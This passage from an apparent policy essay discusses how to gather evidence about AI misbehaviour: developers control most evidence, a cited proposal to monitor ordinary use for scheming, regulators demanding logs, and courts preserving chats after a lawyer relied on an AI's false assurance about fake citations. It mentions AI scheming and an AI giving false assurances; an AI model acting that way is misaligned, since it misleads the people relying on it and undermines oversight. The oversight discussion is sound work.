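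The hardest problem is that developers control most of the evidence about their own models. They can investigate internally, but Ezell and colleagues note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, and that outsiders can't check the analysis. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* proposes monitoring ordinary use for deceptive behaviour while protecting customers' privacy. If the developer does the monitoring, outsiders would still have to trust its account. A regulator could demand the logs, or give independent investigators secure access to the same version of the model.

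Users can be selective too. A lawyer has reason to produce the AI's false assurance, as Schwartz did with his screenshots, while the developer has reason to point to the warning the lawyer ignored. Courts could reduce this problem without any new reporting system. A judge who orders a lawyer to explain a fake citation could also order him to preserve the whole conversation and to produce its date, the name of the model and any parts that privilege does not protect.
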